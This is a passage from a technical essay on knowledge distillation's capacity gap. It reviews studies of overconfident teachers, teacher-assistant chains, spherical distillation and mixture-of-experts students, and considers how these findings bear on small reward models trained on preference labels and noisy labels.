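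A student with 256 units in each of its two hidden layers improved and then got worse as the teacher's width increased. Much smaller students couldn't learn the task, and large ones matched their teachers. Something similar happened when the researchers fixed the teacher's width at 512 and gave it more and more training data, so the teacher's size alone was not the cause. They found that the U-shape appears only if the puzzle has both easy and hard cases, as the mathematical model suggests. But they plotted only overall loss and accuracy, and we can't tell from these whether the better teachers had become worse at the easy cases. Hard cases might also do damage more directly, because a network uses the same weights for both kinds of case, and fitting the hard ones may disturb what it has learned about the easy ones. The mathematical model excludes this possibility by making the components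 independent.

There is some evidence of unreachable targets in language models too. Busbridge and colleagues compared the confidence of a 198-million-parameter student with that of its teachers, token by token. The student had the most trouble where the teacher was most confident. When the student was unsure of the next token, larger teachers tended to be more confident than it was, as one would expect if they used clues that the student couldn't.

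### Overconfident targets

Strong image classifiers often put nearly all their probability on one class. A student then learns little about how the other classes compare, even though the teacher has that information.

In the earlier BMW example, a temperature of 4 gave 65% for BMW, 24% for garbage truck and 11% for carrot. Suppose a stronger teacher raises BMW's logit from 6 to 12 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The probabilities become 89%, 7% and 3%. Garbage truck is still about twice as likely as carrot, but the difference between them shrinks from 13 percentage points to 4.

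Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, found this pattern in real networks. They trained teachers on CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and looked at the probabilities of wrong classes related to the right one. These probabilities varied less in the larger teachers, with a standard deviation of 0.025 for a small teacher and 0.010 and 0.008 for two larger ones, but the order of the classes hardly changed. The three teachers' rank correlations with a set of reference rankings, such as oak above palm in similarity to maple, were 0.64, 0.66 and 0.65. This agreement is partly built in, because the researchers took the reference rankings from the networks' own average outputs. Comparing teachers directly with each other on CIFAR-10 gave correlations that were almost all above 0.85.

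If larger teachers have the same information in a fainter form, amplifying it should help. Li, Fan and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of student and dataset. The students' average accuracy was 60.5% without a teacher, 62.5% with a small teacher and 61.6% with a large one. Dividing the large teacher's logit for the correct class by a higher temperature than its other logits raised the average to 63.4%, and choosing the temperatures separately for each image raised it to 64.0%. The researchers didn't use two temperatures with the small teachers in this comparison, but they did with teachers of many sizes in separate tests on CIFAR-100, where the decline in student accuracy with teacher size largely disappeared.

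This weakens Cho and Hariharan's case against overconfidence, because they used a single temperature for all classes. In the BMW example, a temperature of 8 lowers the confident teacher's probability for BMW to 67%, but leaves garbage truck and carrot only 6 points apart. Dividing the BMW logit by 8 and the others by 4 gives exactly the original 65%, 24% and 11%.

An overconfident teacher is also poorly calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) distilled 17 teachers into each of two students on CIFAR-100. The teacher's calibration error accounted for 92% and 90% of the variation in the two students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for only 68% and 56%.

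They explain this by splitting an overconfident teacher's distribution into a calibrated part and the hard label, $p_i \approx (1-k)\,p_i^{\text{cal}} + k\,y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. Substituting this into the distillation loss raises the weight on the hard label from $1-\lambda$ to $1-\lambda+\lambda k$. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and $k = 0.5$, the hard label effectively gets 55% of the weight instead of 10%, so the student gets much less distillation than the developer intended.

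The 17 teachers differ in many ways, so the correlation across them could have other causes. Kim and colleagues therefore also varied the temperature of a given teacher's outputs, which changes its calibration but not its accuracy. Students trained with ordinary distillation gained between 0.13 and 0.99 percentage points in six pairings of similar networks. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) reports a larger effect in a comparison of ordinary teachers with Bayesian ones, which represent uncertainty about their own weights. In the best case, a Bayesian teacher that was only 0.26% more accurate than an ordinary one made the student 3.18% more accurate.

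Overconfidence can't fully explain the capacity gap, because the gap also appears without it. The language-model teachers in the scaling-law experiments had calibration errors of only 0.4% to 0.6%, and a temperature of 1 worked best. Very large classifiers don't always become overconfident either. *Distilling Double Descent* (2021) describes an ImageNet teacher that could have memorised its training set, yet the entropy of its predictions (a measure of how spread out they are) settled at about 0.60, compared with 0 for a hard label.

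Another exception comes from a task with only two classes, where there is just one wrong answer and so nothing to rank. In *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023) divided the classes of CIFAR-100 into two groups and trained students to tell the groups apart. They trained one student, a widened version of the old and simple LeNet, in eight ways. Each time, it did worse with a 110-layer teacher than with a slightly less accurate 56-layer one, though only by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, with three runs per result. An overconfident teacher could still hide which images are borderline, so the result counts only against the part of the explanation that concerns wrong classes.

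### Training that misses the solution

A student may be large enough to represent its teacher and still fail to match it, because training adjusts the weights in small steps and can settle on a worse solution.

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving the student the same design as the teacher, a 20-layer network for CIFAR-100. The student could therefore match the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. After 300 passes through the data, however, student and teacher predicted the same class for only 79% of the training images. After 5,000 passes, far more than usual, they agreed on 83%. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, lowered agreement.

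The researchers then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights. With up to 25% of the teacher's weights in the mix, the student still settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, its agreement with the teacher jumped to almost perfect. Using the teacher's own starting weights made no difference, so the student had to begin fairly close to the teacher's final weights.

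Here, a student with as much capacity as its teacher also failed to match it, which casts doubt on Cho and Hariharan's conclusion that their students were too small. When Stanton and colleagues used a group of networks as the teacher, making the student larger barely improved its agreement with the teacher.

More data didn't solve the problem. In tests with 56-layer networks, adding artificial images to the training set raised the student's agreement with its teacher on new images, but never to 80%. Agreement on the training images fell to 95% with 50,000 artificial images, and to as low as 60% when the researchers rotated, flipped and recoloured the images instead. A student needs many examples to identify what its teacher does, but more examples also make it harder to match the teacher on all of them.

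Small networks on easy tasks don't have this difficulty. A LeNet student learned to match an identical teacher's predictions on more than 99% of new handwritten digits. Stanton and colleagues show that training can fail, but not that it fails more with a stronger teacher, which would be needed to explain the capacity gap. The building-block model still has a U-shape when training is perfect, so the effect can occur without optimisation trouble.

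### Supervision complexity

Some targets are easier than others for a given student. Harutyunyan and colleagues measure this by asking whether the targets treat examples alike when the student also treats them alike. Let $Y$ be the list of targets and $K$ a table of how similar the student finds each pair of examples. The supervision complexity is

$$Y^\top K^{-1} Y$$

Suppose the student gives two examples a similarity of 0.8, where 1 means identical. If both have the target 1, the complexity is 1.1. If one has the target 1 and the other −1, the complexity is 10, because the student has to separate two examples that it represents similarly. Softer targets of 0.5 and −0.5 reduce this to 2.5.

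For a neural network, $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Two examples are similar under $K$ if a training step on one would also change the network's output for the other. The same targets can therefore be simple for one network and complex for another, and their complexity can change as a network trains.

Harutyunyan and colleagues prove a limit on the student's error for a class of simpler models called kernel classifiers. For a task with two classes, the following holds with high probability:

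$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} + \text{margin loss} + \frac{2\sqrt{Y^\top K^{-1}Y}+2}{\gamma n}\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}K} + \text{sampling term}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\operatorname{tr}K$ is the sum of the diagonal of $K$, and $\gamma$ is an adjustable margin. The margin loss is high if the student's outputs disagree with the teacher's choice or agree by less than $\gamma$. The sampling term depends mainly on $n$ and shrinks as $n$ grows.

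A stronger teacher lowers the teacher's error, but if its targets are also more complex for the student, the third term rises and the total can go up. A higher temperature makes the targets softer and less complex, but it also brings the student's outputs closer to zero, which increases the margin loss. This would explain why a moderate temperature often works best.

In experiments on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a 56-layer teacher was 72.0% accurate and a 110-layer teacher was 73.4% accurate. At a temperature of 4, the LeNet student reached 59.9% with the weaker teacher and 59.0% with the stronger one, compared with about 47% without a teacher. A 20-layer student, whose design suits images better, reached 71.6% with the weaker teacher and 71.2% with the stronger one.

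The researchers also tracked complexity during training on the two-class task. At first, the targets from the finished 56-layer teacher were as complex for the LeNet student as random labels. They then had the student learn from copies of the teacher saved during its training, from earliest to latest, so that the targets gradually became harder. On the 100-class task, this raised the student's accuracy from 59.9% to 66.1%. The last copy was the same finished teacher, so the gain must have come from the gradual increase in difficulty. This is good evidence that complexity matters in general, but weaker evidence that it causes the capacity gap, because with gradual targets at a temperature of 4, the stronger teacher's disadvantage shrank from 0.9 points to 0.3 on the 100-class task but stayed at 0.7 on the two-class one.

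The formula gives only an upper bound on the student's error, so a higher bound doesn't mean the error is higher. It applies to neural networks only as far as they behave like kernel classifiers. Harutyunyan and colleagues also cite a warning that such bounds can fail to explain why kernel methods do well with noisy labels, and preference labels are often noisy. Their main complexity measurements were for the 56-layer teacher, so they don't establish that the 110-layer teacher's targets were more complex.

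### Copying the teacher without improving at the task

A student can copy its teacher well and still gain nothing by it, though the explanations so far mostly assume that a student does badly because it can't copy its teacher.

Stanton and colleagues distilled a 56-layer network into another of the same design. With a small training set, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As they added artificial images, the student matched the teacher more closely but became less accurate. When the teacher was a group of three networks, much more accurate than any single one, copying it more closely made the student slightly more accurate. Harutyunyan and colleagues found no clear relation between a student's accuracy on new images and how often it agreed with its teacher on the training images.

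*On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only weak correlations between fidelity and performance in language models that solve mathematics problems or follow instructions. The teacher's signal still mattered, because adding heavy random noise to the teacher's logits cut a half-billion-parameter student's score from 55.9% to 5.9%.

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) analyses the problem mathematically. Its model has a true function, a teacher and a student, each a neural network with one hidden layer. The true function depends on a hidden factor that the teacher can't represent. Because the student trains only on the teacher's outputs, strengthening this factor doesn't change the student's training or how well it imitates the teacher, but it does increase the student's error on the real task. A developer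 who tracked only the distillation loss wouldn't notice the increase.

They measure each error as half the average squared difference and write the student's true error minus its imitation error as

$$\Delta = E_{t_0t} + \mathbb{E}\big[(t_0-t)(t-s)\big]$$

The first term is the teacher's own error. The second depends on whether the student departs from the teacher where the teacher is wrong. Suppose the right output is 1 and the teacher gives 0.6. A student that also gives 0.6 has an imitation error of 0 and a true error of 0.08. A student that gives 0.7 has a higher imitation error, 0.005, but a lower true error, 0.045, because it departs from the teacher in the direction of the right output.

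This doesn't produce a capacity gap by itself. If the student copies perfectly, the second term is zero and the student's true error equals the teacher's, so a better teacher always produces a better student. The explanation works only if the stronger teacher is worse at the task that matters, or if its mistakes are easier for the student to learn. The first is realistic for reward models, because a labeler can be better at recognising correct answers but worse at judging clarity, as Wang and colleagues' reasoning judge was. A student that copied such a labeler faithfully would probably inherit both traits.

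### Soft targets and hard labels

A labeler's overconfidence can harm a reward model only if the model learns from the labeler's probabilities, because a label that records only the labeler's choice doesn't include its confidence. Overconfidence would explain why Bai and colleagues got better behaviour by making near-certain labels less extreme.

The model with building blocks also depends on soft targets, at least in the form worked out above. Suppose the task is only to say whether the true function is positive or negative. The teacher with four components outputs 0.7071 times the true function, which always has the same sign as the true function, so all its hard labels are correct. The damage in the example came entirely from the size of the targets. Hard labels can also be unreachable, because a correct choice can depend on something the student can't compute, and such a label is effectively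 noise for the student.

Training can fail with either hard or soft labels. Supervision complexity can also be high with either, and may be higher with hard labels because softening the targets is one way to reduce it. Misspecification affects both kinds of label too, because a teacher that doesn't account for some part of the task will make wrong choices as well as give wrong probabilities.

Few of the experiments in this area use hard labels. *Distilling Double Descent* found that students learned well from a teacher's hard labels and better from its soft ones. Busbridge and colleagues trained some language models on only the teacher's most likely token. Those students were overconfident about real text, but less so with larger teachers, so a stronger teacher improved calibration. But a better-calibrated student could still choose the wrong token more often.

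## Intermediate teachers and other remedies

If a strong teacher's targets are too hard for a small student, a developer can first train a medium-sized model on those targets and then use it to teach the student. Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues proposed this intermediate teacher, or teacher assistant, in *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019).

### The teacher-assistant method

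Mirzadeh and colleagues used a plain image classifier with only two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, as the student. They distilled similar networks with 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers into it. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, larger teachers were more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell as the teacher grew. When they kept the teacher at ten layers and shrank the student, the benefit of distillation over ordinary training also grew and then declined.

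"Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant" describes three effects of using a larger teacher. The teacher predicts better, which helps the student, but it is also harder to copy and its soft targets are closer to hard labels. According to the paper, better prediction outweighs the two harmful effects at first, but not once the teacher is very large. A teacher assistant, which is a model sized between the teacher and the student, should reduce both harmful effects, though it is less accurate than the large teacher.

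The method has three steps:

1. Train the large teacher, or take an existing one.
2. Train the assistant with the usual distillation loss, using the teacher's outputs as soft targets.
3. Train the student with the same loss, using the assistant's outputs. The student never sees the teacher's.

The loss includes the true labels throughout. The table shows the student's accuracy (%) for plain networks and for residual networks, a more advanced design with shortcuts between layers.

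| Networks and dataset | Student's and teacher's size | No distillation | Direct distillation | Through an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, CIFAR-10 | 2 and 10 | 70.16 | 72.57 | 73.51 |
| Plain, CIFAR-100 | 2 and 10 | 41.09 | 44.57 | 44.92 |
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 8 and 110 | 88.52 | 88.65 | 88.98 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 8 and 110 | 61.37 | 61.41 | 61.82 |
| Residual, ImageNet | 14 and 50 | 65.20 | 66.60 | 67.36 |

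The assistant raises test accuracy by 0.33 to 0.94 percentage points over direct distillation. Each accuracy is the best from 120 trials with different settings, so all of them are optimistic, and Mirzadeh and colleagues don't report how much results vary between runs. A gain of a third of a point is therefore weak evidence, but the gain is positive in all five rows.

### Choosing the assistant

With a two-layer student and a ten-layer teacher, a four-layer assistant worked best. On CIFAR-10 the student reached 73.51% accuracy with that assistant, 73.15% with a six-layer one and 72.75% with an eight-layer one. Mirzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the four-layer network's accuracy, which is closer to the midpoint between the student's and the teacher's than that of the six-layer network, even though six layers is halfway in depth. Most of the improvement from two layers to ten comes from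 the first few added layers.

The residual networks fit the same rule. The best assistant size was 14 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100, in each case the size closest to the midpoint in accuracy. An assistant of size 56, near the midpoint of 59 between sizes 8 and 110, gave the worst results of the four tested. The rule also agrees with Busbridge and colleagues' finding that a teacher's loss matters more than its size. But it is only a rule of thumb from four cases, and in one of them the best two assistants differed by just 0.08 points.

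Mirzadeh and colleagues write that an assistant of any size improves on direct distillation. But in their tables, the plain student on CIFAR-100 reached 44.28% accuracy with an eight-layer assistant and 44.57% without one.

The student benefited from what the assistant had learned from the large teacher, not just from having a smaller teacher. Distilled assistants produced better students than networks of the same size that had learned only from the true labels, though the difference was small for eight-layer assistants. The large teacher may have helped only by making the assistant more accurate.

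### Why two steps might be easier than one

Mirzadeh and colleagues support the method with a bound from statistical learning theory. When a student $s$ learns from a teacher $t$,

$$R(s) - R(t) \le O\left(\frac{|\mathcal{F}_s|}{n^{\alpha_{st}}}\right) + \epsilon_{st}$$

$R$ is the error rate, $|\mathcal{F}_s|$ measures the student's capacity, and $n$ is the number of training examples. The exponent $\alpha_{st}$ lies between ½ and 1 and is higher for targets that are easier to learn. The last term, $\epsilon_{st}$, is the error that remains because the student can't represent the teacher exactly. Adding an assistant replaces this bound with the sum of two bounds, one for each step.

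This calculation assumes 10,000 examples and ignores differences in capacity. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first term for direct distillation is $1/10{,}000^{0.5} = 0.01$. If using an assistant raises $\alpha$ to 0.75 for both steps, each contributes 0.001, and the total is 0.002. If it raises $\alpha$ only to 0.55, each step contributes 0.0063 and the total is 0.0126, which is worse than direct distillation. An assistant therefore helps only if it makes each step much easier, unless there is a great deal of data.

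The argument also requires the two representation errors to add up to no more than $\epsilon_{st}$, which Mirzadeh and colleagues assume without proof. If $\epsilon$ is read as a distance, the assumption is doubtful, because the distance between two points can't be reduced by going through a third. They acknowledge that they compare upper bounds rather than actual errors. The bound makes the idea plausible, but the case for assistants depends on the experiments.

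### Longer chains and accumulated errors

Using several assistants instead of one improved the student only slightly in an experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues. They trained plain networks on CIFAR-100, going from a ten-layer teacher to a two-layer student by every path with even numbers of layers. The full chain, with assistants of eight, six and four layers, gave a student with 45.14% accuracy. The four-layer assistant alone gave 44.92%, so two more rounds of training added 0.22 points.

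They also offer a proof that the longest possible chain is best, assuming that inserting an assistant always helps and that the more accurate of two equally sized teachers is always better. Under these assumptions, any chain that skips a size could be improved by filling the gap. For developers who can train only a few assistants, they describe a search that builds the best long chain from the best shorter ones. This needs far fewer training runs than trying every combination.

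Son, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants*, object that errors accumulate along a chain of assistants, a problem they call an error avalanche. Each assistant learns from the one before it and passes on that model's mistakes along with its own. If each of eight steps lost 1% of the correct answers and nothing restored them, the student would keep 92% of them.

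Their remedy is to let every model learn from all the larger ones. In a chain with two assistants, the second learns from the teacher and the first assistant, and the student learns from all three. With $n$ assistants the student's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_S = (n+1)(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}} + \lambda\left(\mathcal{L}_{T\to S} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{A_i\to S}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}$ is the loss on the true labels and the other terms measure the mismatch with the teacher $T$ and with each assistant $A_i$. These are the results for the ten-layer teacher and two-layer student on CIFAR-100:

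| Number of assistants | Ordinary chain | Dense guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.57% | 45.85% |
| 3 | 45.14% | 48.92% |
| 7 | 44.07% | 49.56% |

The ordinary chain with seven assistants did worse than the chain with one, which contradicts the claim that the longest chain is best. With dense guidance, accuracy rose each time.

It's less clear that accumulated errors are the reason. In the three-assistant chain, accuracy rose from 56.19% for the teacher to 56.75% for the eight-layer assistant and 57.53% for the six-layer assistant. It fell only when the networks became much smaller, to 52.87% with four layers and 45.14% with two. Son and colleagues also found that neighbouring models in an ordinary chain shared more of their mistakes than neighbours under dense guidance, especially near the student. Accumulated errors would produce this overlap, but so would a student copying its only teacher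 well.

Dense guidance also gives the student several teachers at once, which might help by itself. Son and colleagues tested this with groups of independently trained teachers. The student reached 42.57% accuracy with four ten-layer teachers, and 43.25% with teachers of ten, eight, six and four layers. Both are far below the 48.92% reached with dense guidance, so the benefit seems to depend on the assistants having learned from the larger models. In the same comparison, direct distillation scored 42.56%, two points below the figure that Mirzadeh and colleagues report for the same pair of networks, which makes an ordinary chain look considerably more useful.

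Gains on stronger networks are smaller. In Son and colleagues' tests of three other network pairs on CIFAR-100, ordinary chains beat direct distillation by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.69 points, and dense guidance beat it by 1.32, 1.26 and 1.42. For the pair closest in size, a method without assistants beat dense guidance. On ImageNet, an 18-layer student of a 34-layer teacher reached 70.66% accuracy with direct distillation, 71.37% with one assistant and 71.73% with dense guidance.

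### Removing the teacher's confidence

An intermediate teacher produces softer targets because it is smaller. *Reducing the Teacher-Student Gap via Spherical Knowledge Distillation* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2020) instead keeps the large teacher and removes its confidence from the targets.

The logits (6, 2, −1) from the BMW example give BMW a probability of 98.1%. Doubling them to (12, 4, −2) raises it to 99.97%. As arrows in space, the two lists point in the same direction and differ only in length. Spherical distillation rescales every list of logits $f$ to a common length $\bar{l}$, the teacher's average:

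$$\hat{f} = \bar{l}\,\frac{f}{\lVert f\rVert}$$

Both lists then produce the same target. The student's logits are treated the same way, so the student has to match the teacher's relative scores for the classes but not its confidence.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the length of the teacher's logits helps students by training them to match only that length, alongside the true labels. In four of five pairings on CIFAR-100, the student did worse than with the labels alone. Rescaling the teacher's logits improved on ordinary distillation by 0.3 to 0.8 points, and rescaling both the teacher's and the student's improved on it by 0.8 to 2.2 points.

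The method also nearly removed the capacity gap on ImageNet. An 18-layer student was 69.9% accurate without a teacher and slightly worse with ordinary distillation. With spherical distillation, it reached 72.80%, 73.01%, 72.85% and 72.70% with teachers of 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. Some of the improvement came from longer training, since the student reached 72.3% with the 34-layer teacher before Guo and colleagues added ten more passes through the data. Cho and Hariharan used a 50-layer teacher whose training had stopped early, and their student reached 70.95% with direct distillation and 70.65% with distillation in several stages, so the extra stages didn't help there.

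This remedy does not carry over to preference pairs. When a labeler compares two answers, its label records only how strongly it prefers one of them. Removing the strength would leave only which answer it prefers, so a 60% label and a 99% label for the same answer would become the same hard label.

### Giving the student more capacity

The most direct remedy is a larger student, but larger models normally need more computation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, avoid most of that increase with a mixture of experts. They replace one block in each layer of the student with four parallel blocks, called experts. A small routing component sends each token to only one of them, so the student has more parameters but the computation per token barely changes.

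The teachers were two sizes of BERT, an older language model from Google. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT-base scored 86.7 and BERT-large scored 88.3. Each cell in the table gives the student's score with BERT-base as the teacher, then with BERT-large.

| Student's layers | Direct distillation | Through an assistant | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84.5 → 85.1 | 84.5 → 85.2 | 84.7 → 85.2 |
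| 4 | 83.4 → 83.2 | 83.4 → 84.0 | 83.9 → 84.2 |
| 3 | 82.5 → 82.0 | 82.3 → 82.2 | 82.6 → 83.1 |

The six-layer student has no capacity gap. The four-layer student does slightly worse with the stronger teacher, and an assistant reverses this. For the three-layer student, an assistant only reduces the drop in performance, while the mixture of experts turns it into a gain. All the differences are below one point, and one of the tasks has only about 300 test examples, so the pattern across rows is stronger evidence than any single cell.

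The extra capacity increased the three-layer student from 17.2 to 28.3 million parameters, which take up memory even when idle, and made it process text about 11% more slowly. When Zhang and colleagues distilled it back into an ordinary three-layer model, accuracy rose slightly on one large dataset but fell from 67.0% to 64.3% on a small one, below the 66.1% that the ordinary model had scored without this intermediate step. There is also a limit to how small the student can be. A mixture-of-experts student with three very narrow layers scored 77.7 with either teacher.

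This trade could be attractive for reward models because their cost per score matters a lot. A developer with memory to spare could add experts instead of choosing a weaker labeler.

### Recent tests on language models

Several groups have since tried intermediate teachers on models that write text. *LANTERN* (2025) distilled a 7-billion-parameter model into a 0.5-billion-parameter model that explains how well a person fits a job. Direct distillation scored 0.714 on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words an output shares with a reference text, while distilling through a 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.772. *MiCoTA* (2025) merges models to create an intermediate teacher, which writes solutions with reasoning of intermediate length for small students.

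In *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a distillation chain from the four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 27.94 on a test of following instructions. The smallest, with 117 million, scored 23.30 after direct distillation and 26.02 at the end of the chain. The two models in between scored 27.77 and 27.63, so most of the drop in score along the chain came in the last step.

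These gains are larger than those for image classifiers, but the comparisons don't hold compute equal. *LANTERN* acknowledges that its two-stage method takes more compute to train. Each model in the GPT-2 chain trained for 5,000 steps, and reaching the smallest one took three rounds of distillation. Shi and colleagues include a test of "compute fairness", but it compares their method with another way of initialising a small model, not with a longer run of direct distillation. Longer training is a serious alternative explanation, since Beyer and colleagues found that students of large teachers can keep improving for a very long time.

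A developer might accept the extra compute, because it is needed only once and the finished student takes no more compute to run. But an assistant trained for a single student is hard to justify on compute alone. Busbridge and colleagues find that distilling one student takes more compute than training it in the ordinary way, if the teacher's training is counted. An assistant is easier to justify if it already exists or can teach many students.

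*Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison. Every student had the same training budget, and the teachers were existing models, so no assistant had to be trained. In one condition, the student learned from a weaker teacher for the first half of training and a stronger one for the second. The experiments covered eight combinations of student and task, across mathematics, science questions and common sense, with three runs each.

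When used alone, the weaker and stronger teachers gave results within 0.4 points of each other. Switching from the weak teacher to the strong one beat the better single teacher by 0 to 2.2 points, averaging about 0.9. Many of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs. The benefit was more reliable when Cao and colleagues also sorted the problems, so that the weak teacher covered the easy ones and the strong teacher the hard ones. Sorting by the student's own loss gave gains of 1.6 to 3.7 points. Reversing the order of either the teachers or the problems removed most of the gain.

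A smaller experiment suggests why. A 0.5-billion-parameter student was trained on only the easiest or only the hardest fifth of a set of school mathematics problems. When trained on the easy problems, the student reached 44.0% accuracy with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 43.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. When trained on the hard problems, it did better with the larger teacher, reaching 42.4% compared with 42.0%. Both teachers solved nearly all the easy problems, but the smaller one's solutions were slightly more predictable to the student. The differences are tiny, but they are in the same direction as the main results.

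When the student's budget is held equal, a sequence of teachers helps a little, and matching the sequence to difficulty helps more. This doesn't show whether Mirzadeh and colleagues' original method would still help with an equal budget, because here the weaker teacher had not learned from the stronger one.

### What an assistant can add

If a student learns only from an assistant, and the assistant learned only from a large teacher, everything the student is taught about the task comes from the teacher. If the teacher fails to detect an invented quotation in an answer, the labels used to train the assistant contain no information that the quotation is invented.

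An assistant can still be right more often than its teacher, as the eight- and six-layer networks were. Those networks also trained on the true labels, which could correct some of the teacher's errors. Random errors can also average out, because a model that learns the general pattern in many labels will not reproduce occasional mistakes. But the student could have learned from the same labels directly. An assistant distilled in this way can therefore help only by making the targets easier to learn or through regularisation, which keeps the student from fitting chance patterns in its training data. A ready-made assistant, like the weaker teachers in Cao and colleagues' experiments, may also have knowledge that did not come from the teacher.

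There is good evidence that easier targets can help a student even when the final teacher already answers everything correctly. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied sparse parity, a puzzle in which the answer depends on whether a few hidden positions in a long row of bits contain an odd number of ones. They had the student learn from copies of the teacher saved during the teacher's own training. These copies gave the student guidance that the finished teacher did not, and Panigrahi and colleagues prove that a student taught this way can learn from fewer examples. The gains that Harutyunyan and colleagues found from gradually harder targets fit the same explanation.

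In *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation*, Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues (2024) looked for similar effects inside the student by measuring how strongly an 18-layer network's features correlated with the meaning of the correct labels. In the last group of layers, the correlation was 0.0063 without a teacher, 0.0052 after direct distillation from a 101-layer teacher, and 0.0082 with a 50-layer assistant between them. This order is consistent with the assistant's targets being easier to use, but all three correlations are close to zero.

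Regularisation seems to play a part in dense guidance. When Son and colleagues ignored each teacher at random a quarter of the time, the two-layer student's accuracy rose from 48.92% to 50.15%, even though it got less information from its teachers.

None of these experiments trained a reward model on preference pairs. An assistant might help there if the labeler returns only a choice, because a medium-sized model trained on those choices would give probabilities. If the choice depends on checking a difficult proof, an assistant that can't check it might give a label close to 50%, and the small reward model would no longer have to fit a confident label based on a proof it can't check. An assistant that can check the proof would pass on the same confident label, so it wouldn't help.

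## What a small reward model can learn from a preference label

The capacity gap extends to this setting only if its causes are still present when the teacher labels pairs of answers and the student is a reward model. Showing that the two losses have the same form is therefore not enough to establish Premise 2.

### How preference labelling differs from distillation

A preference label contains much less information than a teacher's full distribution. In ordinary distillation, every token comes with a probability for each entry in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A hard preference label records only which of two whole answers was preferred, which takes a single bit. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained their Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 26 million pairs, whose labels would fit in about 3 megabytes.

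A one-bit preference label doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 grade the difference on a four-step scale from negligible to distinct. They turned each grade into a margin $m$ and used the loss $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$, which pushes the scores further apart when the difference in quality is large. Adding the margin raised accuracy from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs that GPT-4 had graded and from 60.8% to 61.7% on a general test set, so leaving out this detail seems to lower accuracy by only about a point.

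A reward model also has an easier task than a student model that learns to write answers. It only has to give the better answer a higher score, so it would still rank every pair correctly if all its score differences were half the right size.

The reward model also usually starts as a trained language model, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Stanton and colleagues' student models started from random weights. A reward model can already represent many properties of a text, and the labels mostly determine how much each one counts towards the score. This should make training less likely to miss a good solution. But if the language model has no internal feature that separates valid proofs from invalid ones, a few megabytes of labels probably won't create one.

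Reward model training can also be short. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with up to 72 billion parameters in a single pass through about 15 million pairs, whereas Beyer and colleagues recommend much longer training.

Hard labels rule out one explanation for the capacity gap, overconfident probabilities, and pretraining makes another, failed training, less likely. Unreachable targets, supervision complexity and a labeler that misjudges part of the task can still do harm. So premise 2 holds in a weaker form, where any harm must come from which answers the labeler prefers.

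### Random errors in the labels

Normally, more accurate labels help. Suppose one answer in a pair is clearly better, and the labeler picks the wrong one at random with probability $e$. If $\Delta$ is the better answer's score minus the other's, the expected loss is the same as the loss for a soft label with $\pi = 1-e$. It is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = 1-e$, which gives

$$\Delta = \log\frac{1-e}{e}$$

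The learned reward gap is 1.39 when 20% of the labels are wrong and 2.94 when 5% are wrong. The more accurate labeler roughly doubles the gap, but the reward model scores the better answer higher in both cases. With enough data, this is true for any error rate below 50%.

Accuracy is worth paying for because data is limited in practice. Random errors at rate $e$ multiply a feature's average effect on the labels by $1-2e$, which is 0.6 at a 20% error rate and 0.9 at 5%. The number of pairs needed to detect a feature that only slightly favours an answer grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$, so a developer would need about 2.25 times as many pairs at a 20% error rate as at 5%.

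In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels directly. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preferences, and then trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 percentage points. Swapping 50%, which makes the labels pure noise, lowered it by 17.4 points, to chance.

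The score gaps shrank much faster. The smaller model's average gap halved when Wu swapped 16.3% of the labels, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%. This is close to what the formula predicts. If 10% to 15% of the original labels were already wrong, as Wu estimates, the gap for a clear-cut pair should halve when about 20% are swapped. The larger model may tolerate more noise because of its size, but the two also differ in design.

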